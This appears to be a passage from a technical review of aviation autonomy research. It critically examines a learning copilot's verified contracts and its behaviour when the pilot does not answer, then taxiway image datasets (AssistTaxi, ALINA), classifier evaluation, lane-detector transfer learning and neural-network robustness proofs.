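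The architecture model does not include the learning itself. The researchers intend a pilot's "agree" to make similar warnings more likely in future and a "disagree" to make them less likely, but they leave the meaning of "likely" to the learning algorithm. The proofs therefore cover the limits on what the copilot may learn and the exchange of messages it learns from. They do not show that it learns the right preference, or that it learns at all.

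An advantage of leaving out the learning is that a proof relying only on the contracts described in the paper should hold whatever the copilot has learned at levels 1 and 2, because those contracts do not dictate its judgement there. The weakness is that the central property restricts an aircraft's continued use of a sensor only if the copilot judges that sensor unreliable. If a pilot has trained the copilot to ignore level 2 GPS errors, it treats GPS as reliable at that level, and the property is satisfied even while the aircraft navigates by a GPS reading with a level 2 error.

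The proofs also assume that the software meets its contract, but the earlier Soar agent did not meet its contract. The 2025 paper reports no new model-checking results for the three-sensor agent, so the evidence that its software stays within the fixed limits comes from simulation.

### Training with a scripted pilot

In the 2025 experiments, the researchers scripted the pilot's answers instead of using human pilots, to collect data faster. After training trials with random errors, they ran test trials in which the error rose step by step until it reached the safety threshold. They then flew the trained agent in X-Plane, including flights in which it got no input from a pilot and switched sensors by itself.

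Ganeriwala and colleagues conclude that the agent learned the pilot's preferences. They support this with charts and examples of learned scores, but don't report the percentage of correct warnings or the number of flights. They also describe the preferences inconsistently. In their description of the experiment, the scripted pilot wanted a warning whenever the error reached level 2, which began at an error value of 9, so every sensor should have no warning at level 1 and a warning at level 2. No sensor in their table of preferences has that pattern.

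| Sensor | Preference at level 1 | Preference at level 2 | What the paper reports the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Warn | Do not warn | A tendency to warn at lower errors, with a warning displayed at 9 |
| Lidar | Warn | Warn | Warnings at both levels, but a score of −1.00 for warning at low errors |
| IMU | Do not warn | Do not warn | Warnings mainly at higher errors, but a score of 0.95 for warning at low errors |

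If "low" means level 1, the lidar and IMU scores are the opposite of the preferences in the table. The −1.00 for lidar means the agent learned not to give a warning the pilot wanted, and the 0.95 for the IMU means it learned to give an unwanted one. Swapping the two sensors' labels would make both scores fit, so a labeling mistake is one possible explanation. But that would not explain why the text describes the IMU as producing warnings at higher errors, even though the pilot wanted no IMU warnings at either level.

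The GPS result only partly matches the table. A tendency to warn at lower errors agrees with it, but the displayed warning at 9 does not, because level 2 begins there and the table has "do not warn" for that level. The GPS preference is also strange, since few pilots would want to hear about a small error but not a larger one. The researchers may have chosen it to test whether the agent could learn an arbitrary pattern. The experiments show a Soar agent changing its warning behavior in response to rewards, but they are weak evidence that it learned the intended preferences.

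The NASA-led review reports that the team got fewer false alarms when the copilot could learn separate preferences for different kinds of error and different phases of flight. The team also had to prevent what the copilot learned about one error signal from disturbing what it had learned about another. The review calls the reduction in false alarms significant but gives no figures.

### When the pilot does not answer

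Both the learning and the proofs depend on a pilot who responds. To examine what happens when the pilot doesn't, the team used AMASE (Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering), which extends AGREE to model faults. An engineer describes how a component behaves when it fails, and AMASE checks whether the system's requirements still hold when that failure can occur. The team treated the pilot as the faulty component, with the fault being a neutral response to a warning instead of "agree" or "disagree".

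Two requirements failed. One was that the pilot answers, which is false by construction. The other was the central property about keeping an unreliable sensor in use, with its three exceptions. AMASE produced a two-step counterexample.

1. The aircraft is using sensor 1, which has a level 1 error, and the copilot judges it unreliable. The property still holds, because the model treats the sensor as having been reliable before the first step. The copilot recommends sensor 2. The pilot does not answer.
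2. The error has grown to level 2, and the aircraft is still using sensor 1. The pilot has not disagreed, the sensor was already unreliable at the previous step, and a reliable alternative was available then. None of the three exceptions applies, so the property fails.

This can happen even when the copilot's software works correctly. The copilot finds the fault and recommends a replacement, but never receives the permission it is waiting for.

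The new design includes a rule for this situation. If the pilot does not respond within five seconds, the copilot can switch to a reliable sensor by itself. Ganeriwala and colleagues add that it does so if the error is "within a safety threshold", which is ambiguous. Elsewhere they use almost the same phrase for errors in the safety range, where the copilot always warns. If they mean the same thing here, the rule would not help in the counterexample, where errors reach only levels 1 and 2. If they mean errors below the threshold, the rule covers the counterexample but not the largest errors, when switching matters most.

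The X-Plane flights included such switches, but the paper does not report proving the property for a model that includes the five-second rule. The rule also conflicts with the original contract, which allowed the copilot to change sensors only if the pilot agreed. A proof for the new design would need a revised contract that specifies when silence counts as permission and what happens if the pilot objects after the switch.

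*Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*, a NASA report by Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues (2025), addresses the human side of these assumptions. It calls for research on how people and machines perform as a team and on what makes their communication clear, timely and accurate. The NASA-led review, by the same five authors, gives reasons to doubt that pilots will behave as their contracts require. Crews do not always react to a failure as designers expect, and the industry has no established document on how to validate such expectations in a safety assessment.

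A missing answer may also be fairly common. In another of the reviewed projects, a Penn State team simulated a drone delivery service in which one vehicle had a degraded battery. No monitoring method detected the problem perfectly, and as the workload rose, agents postponed monitoring until it was too late. The agents were simulated, but a pilot dealing with a blocked landing pad could easily take more than five seconds to answer a question about GPS. Neogi and colleagues argue that designers should not count on a pilot to deal with a fault if the pilot lacks the time, situational awareness or practiced skill to do so.

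The severity bar shows the pilot what the copilot has learned to ignore, which may help with awareness, but it does not make the learned preferences correct. In the slides for the review, Neogi and colleagues point out that explaining a system to its users may build trust without establishing that the system is trustworthy. TRANSCEND now studies a similar distinction.

A scripted pilot also leaves out what human pilots contribute when no procedure applies. The review cites data on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 percent of these incidents, and more than 45 percent of those cases had no checklist or defined procedure. Ganeriwala and colleagues propose to continue their work with real sensor data and pilots who have different preferences. Simulator trials with human pilots could also measure how long they take to answer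 a warning and how often they don't answer.

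## Training and testing vision systems for aircraft and cars

The lab's copilot works without a camera. An aircraft that taxis by camera has to find the painted line it should follow in every image, in any light and however worn the paint is. Engineers usually train a neural network to do this with supervised learning, which needs thousands of images in which someone has labeled the pixels that belong to the line. They also need labeled images that they keep out of training to count the network's mistakes.

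Researchers who work on cars have large public collections of labeled road images, but according to *AssistTaxi* (Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), there was no public collection of real images for aircraft on the ground. Boeing had built TaxiNet, a network that follows taxiway centerlines, but kept its images private. Most academic work on verifying such networks relied on images from X-Plane and other simulators.

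### The AssistTaxi images

The Florida Tech team fitted three GoPro cameras in the cockpit of a Piper Warrior, a small single-engine aircraft, with views to the left, center and right. They recorded taxiing, takeoffs and landings at Melbourne Orlando International Airport and at Valkaria, a smaller nearby airport, on one day in May 2022 and one in February 2023. The 15 videos gave them about 350,000 frames, which they usually describe as "more than 300,000".

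The collection is less varied than that number suggests. Ganeriwala and colleagues acknowledge that the images show only daylight and clear skies, and that heat quickly wore down the camera batteries. The public release contains about a fifth of the recordings. It also leaves out every sequence in which the team's first labeling method found no line, so anyone testing a new method on it is probably using the easier images.

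In that first method, a person outlined the area around the line by hand. Software then detected edges inside the outline, fitted straight lines and curves to them, and saved the coordinates. The person had to draw a new outline whenever the scene changed, and three of the videos required 120 outlines.

### How ALINA labels a frame

In *ALINA*, Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues replaced this method with the Advanced Line Identification and Notation Algorithm. ALINA applies the same image-processing steps to every frame. It does not itself learn, but it produces training data for machine learning.

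A person marks the four corners of a trapezoid on the first frame of each video, around the area where the camera should see the line. ALINA then uses this region of interest for the rest of the video.

It then stretches the trapezoid into a rectangle, as if the camera were looking straight down. A pixel at (x, y) moves to (x′, y′):

x′ = (m₁₁x + m₁₂y + m₁₃) / (m₃₁x + m₃₂y + 1)

y′ = (m₂₁x + m₂₂y + m₂₃) / (m₃₁x + m₃₂y + 1)

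The trapezoid's four corners each map to a known point in the rectangle. Each corner gives two equations, so together they give the eight needed to solve for the eight unknown coefficients.

Next, ALINA converts each pixel from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation (how strong the color is) and value (how bright it is), and rescales each to run from 0 to 255 within the frame. It then makes a binary pixel map, in which a pixel is white if its saturation is at least 70 and its value at least 170, and black otherwise. The researchers chose these limits by plotting the colors of taxiway markings in sample frames. They didn't restrict hue, so ALINA selects any bright, strongly colored pixel, which on gray pavement is usually yellow paint.

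Some pixels that pass this test are not paint, so ALINA counts the white pixels in each column of the map and detects a line only if at least one column has 150 or more. With no minimum, 83.33 percent of detections were false. A minimum of 75 cut this to 22.22 percent, and 150 cut it to zero, though Khan and colleagues do not say how many frames this comparison used. If no column reaches 150, ALINA saves an empty file for the frame.

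If there is a line, a search called CIRCLEDAT (Circular Threshold Pixel Discovery and Traversal) collects its pixels. It starts from the line's central point and keeps a list of pixels to visit. When it visits a white pixel, it records that pixel and adds all unvisited pixels within a set radius to the list. It does not search outward from black pixels. With a radius of three, for example, it could cross a two-pixel gap in worn paint but would not reach an isolated patch of glare ten pixels away. Despite the name, the published pseudocode searches a square around each pixel. CIRCLEDAT took 3.33 milliseconds per frame, compared with 10.90 for the team's previous sliding-window search.

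Finally, ALINA reverses the stretching, colors the line red on the original frame and writes the line's pixel coordinates to a text file. The whole process takes about 50 milliseconds per frame, so a desktop computer could label all 60,249 frames from the three videos in under an hour.

### What the 98.45 percent measures

To check the labels, the researchers needed a reference that did not come from ALINA. They watched the three videos, picked 120 frames where the scene changed, and outlined the markings in each by hand. Standard edge-detection software then traced the edges of the paint inside each outline. The team calls the results context-based edge maps. ALINA's score is its recall, the share of reference pixels that it also marked:

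recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

ALINA's recall was 98.45 percent, compared with 91.14 percent for the older method. Recall is a sensible measure because missing a line is a serious error for a taxiing aircraft, but it ignores pixels that an algorithm wrongly marks as paint. An algorithm that marked the entire image as paint would score 100 percent. The researchers do not report precision, the share of marked pixels that really are paint. The test of the 150-pixel minimum checks whether ALINA finds a line where there is none, not whether it marks too much around a real one.

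Khan and colleagues cite the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem to argue that the 120 frames represent all 60,249. The versions they cite apply to independent random samples, but the team chose its frames by eye. The choice may still be a good one, since frames where the scene changes could be harder than average, but the theorems do not support it. The three videos last about 17 minutes in total, so they have roughly 60 frames per second. An aircraft taxiing at 15 knots, for example, would move about 13 centimeters between frames, so the labels cover far fewer than 60,249 distinct scenes.

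### Runways and AssistNet

Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) report in *Runway vs. Taxiway* that ALINA works much less well on runways. Runway markings are mostly white, and white paint has almost no saturation, so it would normally fail ALINA's color test. The researchers changed the limits to admit white and chose new regions of interest by hand, but the algorithm then labeled parts of the horizon and other background as markings. In some frames the propeller broke the detected line into pieces, and in others ALINA found the right-hand line but missed the left. A region of interest that moved with the aircraft might help, but the images don't include the aircraft's position.

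The team first uses a classifier to sort the images into taxiways and runways. ALINA then labels the taxiways, and a separate algorithm, which the team has yet to develop, would label the runways.

The classifier, AssistNet, is a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters across an image to detect patterns such as edges and patches of color. After each layer of filters, a pooling step shrinks the result by keeping only the strongest responses. The final layers combine these responses into a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the image shows a runway or a taxiway.

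The researchers began with 250 images of each kind and used half for training and half for validation. The network kept confusing the two kinds because the surrounding pavement looked alike. The researchers added images with more varied angles and lighting, cropped out the sky and other surroundings, and raised the resolution from 150 by 150 pixels to 400 by 225. After these changes, AssistNet classified 99.5 percent of the validation images correctly. Most of the remaining confusion involved taxiway markings that were faded or partly hidden.

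There are several reasons not to expect 99.5 percent accuracy in use. The team says it divided its labeled images into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 70:20:10. Engineers use a validation set to choose between designs, then use a test set once to see how the chosen design performs on images that had no influence on it. Ganeriwala and colleagues used validation results as intended, to guide each round of changes to the data and the network, but this makes the final validation score optimistic. They don't report accuracy on the test set.

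They also do not state the size of the final dataset. A score of 99.5 percent requires at least about 180 validation images, since one mistake in a smaller set would bring the score below that. With only about 180, the score would reflect a single mistake. If the validation set was 20 percent of the total, the team had 900 or more images.

The most serious question is how the team divided images among the three sets. All the images come from AssistTaxi's 15 videos, and the researchers don't say whether they kept each video within one set. If they shuffled individual frames, nearly identical pictures of the same stretch of pavement could have ended up in both training and validation. The network could then score well by recognizing places it had already seen. Choosing images far apart in time would reduce this problem, but the researchers don't report doing that either.

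*Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026), a study of runway detection during landing, used images from 95 airports for training, 10 others for validation and another 10 for testing, to prevent this kind of leakage. AssistTaxi has images from only two airports, but the lab could still train on one and test on the other.

### Car lanes across datasets

The lab's earlier work on cars had already shown how much a change of dataset matters. Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and Muthalagu studied a lane detector called CondLaneNet in *Cross Dataset Analysis and Network Architecture Repair for Autonomous Car Lane Detection* (2024), first presented at a 2023 conference. They trained the detector on one of two collections of Chinese road images and tested it on both. CULane comes from cars driving around Beijing, and CurveLanes has more bends and forks.

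"Architecture repair" suggests finding a fault in a network and correcting it. What the researchers actually did was replace the backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features before later parts locate the lanes. They took out a standard backbone called ResNet, put in an adapted version of a lighter one called ERFNet, and trained the new network. They measured its size and its F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

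F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 with ResNet | F1 with ERFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CurveLanes | CurveLanes | 0.861 | 0.847 |
| CurveLanes | CULane | 0.655 | 0.692 |
| CULane | CULane | 0.795 | 0.751 |
| CULane | CurveLanes | 0.526 | 0.332 |

The new backbone cut the model's size by more than half, from 1.2 gigabytes to 563 megabytes. The abstract gives the reduction as 46 percent, but that is roughly the share that remained. Accuracy on familiar data fell slightly.

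The change did not solve the problem of moving between datasets. It helped slightly in one direction, but in the other F1 fell from 0.526 to 0.332. Even before the change, the network trained on CULane had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.39 on CurveLanes, so most of the lanes it reported were real, but it missed about three in five of the actual lanes. The researchers suggested, without testing either explanation, that a model trained mostly on straight lanes cannot recognize curved ones, and that ERFNet did worse because it extracts fewer features. They concluded that moving between datasets would need transfer learning, in which a network trained for one task gets further training for a related one.

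### From car lanes to taxiways

The lab's 2024 to 2025 NASA grant on image labeling had two halves, transfer learning and few-shot learning, which aims to teach a model a new setting from four or five images instead of thousands. According to Florida Tech's *NASA Grant Funds Research Exploring Methods of Training Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, doctoral student Parth Ganeriwala led the work on transfer learning and doctoral student Mohammed Abdul Hafeez Khan led the work on few-shot learning. One day in December, they and Bhattacharyya flew at sunrise to collect images with glare, which the original dataset lacked. They also planned to record at night, when pilots follow lights set into the taxiway.

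Bhattacharyya explained the aim of transfer learning using the example of a model that already detects road lanes. The team would train it on other kinds of lines, "hoping it generalizes and keeps the previous knowledge". Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adapt, But Don't Forget*, with support from NASA Langley, and found that ordinary retraining does not preserve what the model had learned before.

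The researchers used CLRerNet, a lane detector that starts from a set of typical lane positions and adjusts them to fit the image. Trained on the road images in CULane, it had an F1 score of 0.0 out of 100 on the taxiway images in AssistTaxi. A taxiway has a line down the middle of the picture, where the detector had learned not to predict one because car lanes have lines on both sides. The researchers then retrained it on 3,500 labeled taxiway images and tested it on 2,000 others. With the ResNet-18 backbone, F1 on taxiways rose to 94.5, but on CULane it fell from 80.4 to 16.3. When they instead retrained a taxiway model on roads, every version scored zero on taxiways. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, which happens because retraining overwrites the weights that held the earlier skill.

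When the team retrained only the detection head, the last part of the network, F1 on taxiways reached 76.9, but F1 on roads still fell, to 5.1.

Their solution was to leave the original network alone and give each new setting its own copy of the later layers. A second network decides which copy to use. It turns each image into a list of numbers, z, and training pushes images from the same dataset together and images from different datasets apart. The researchers average the lists for each dataset k to get a center, μₖ, and send a new image to the nearest one:

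chosen branch = the k that minimizes ‖z − μₖ‖²

The second network identified the right dataset for at least 99.6 percent of images and added about 0.3 milliseconds per image. With the ERFNet backbone, the combined system still scored 79.1 on CULane, and it scored 76.6 on CurveLanes and 86.6 on AssistTaxi. It had 41 percent as many parameters as three separate models. Copying more layers raised the AssistTaxi score to 92.7, but the system then had almost as many parameters as the separate models.

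This result is much stronger than the 2023 backbone swap, but the method avoids forgetting by storing the skills separately, and each new setting adds another branch. Telling a Beijing street from a Florida taxiway is also easy, and an aircraft doesn't need to make that distinction. The method would be more useful for distinguishing dry taxiways from wet ones, or day from night.

It also does not meet the grant's more ambitious goal, a monitor that warns the operator when the vision system receives images it can't handle. The router always chooses the nearest center, however far away, so it would send a picture of a snow-covered taxiway to one of its three branches without any warning. A large distance could trigger a warning, but Khan and colleagues don't report testing this.

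Florida Tech's list of drone and air mobility publications includes a 2026 conference paper on AssistTaxi-v2, a new version of the dataset meant to cover diverse conditions. The list includes no paper on few-shot learning.

### Test accuracy and proof

All of these results are test scores, the share of a finite set of images or pixels that a system got right. They predict performance in use only as far as the test images resemble what the camera will meet. Formal verification of a neural network answers a narrower question with certainty. The usual property is local robustness. Given an image x₀ that network N classifies correctly, and a limit ε:

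N(x) = N(x₀) for every image x that differs from x₀ by at most ε at each pixel

There are far too many such images to test one by one. A verifier analyzes the network's arithmetic to prove that none of them changes the answer, or to find one that does.

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) examines an Airbus prototype that sorts images into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. The prototype classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3 percent). The researchers tried to prove that it was robust to changes in the correctly classified images, and they report noise and brightness results for 1,097 of them. When every pixel could change independently by up to 5 percent of the brightness scale, they proved the classifier robust on 235 images and found counterexamples for 325, and the verifier reached no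 result for the rest. When the whole image became lighter or darker together, by up to 50 percent of the scale, they proved it robust on 958.

Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. A network that labeled every picture "aircraft" would be perfectly robust but useless. A proof about one photograph of a fuel truck doesn't cover another taken from a different angle. A more general proof would need a written specification, which an image classifier does not have.

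The proofs also take a lot of computation, which can grow exponentially with the size of the network, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains for Reluplex, an early verifier. The Airbus network takes grayscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 numbers, while a color image at AssistNet's resolution has 270,000. Computation still limits newer work. For *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), researchers trained a runway classifier for verification and again shrank the images to 32 by 32. They also left out the images a classifier is most likely to get wrong, those in which the runway was neither clearly visible nor practically absent.

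The lab's vision papers report no proofs of this kind, and its proofs about the copilot cover rules and contracts but do not model a camera. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) describes a similar gap in the wider field, where most verification tools treat a network in isolation and separate research studies the safety of the whole vehicle. To add a camera to an architecture like the copilot's, engineers would need a contract for it, for example that on a dry taxiway in daylight the reported line is always within half a meter of the real one. A high test score would make it more believable that the contract holds, and a robustness proof would support it around particular images, but neither would prove it.
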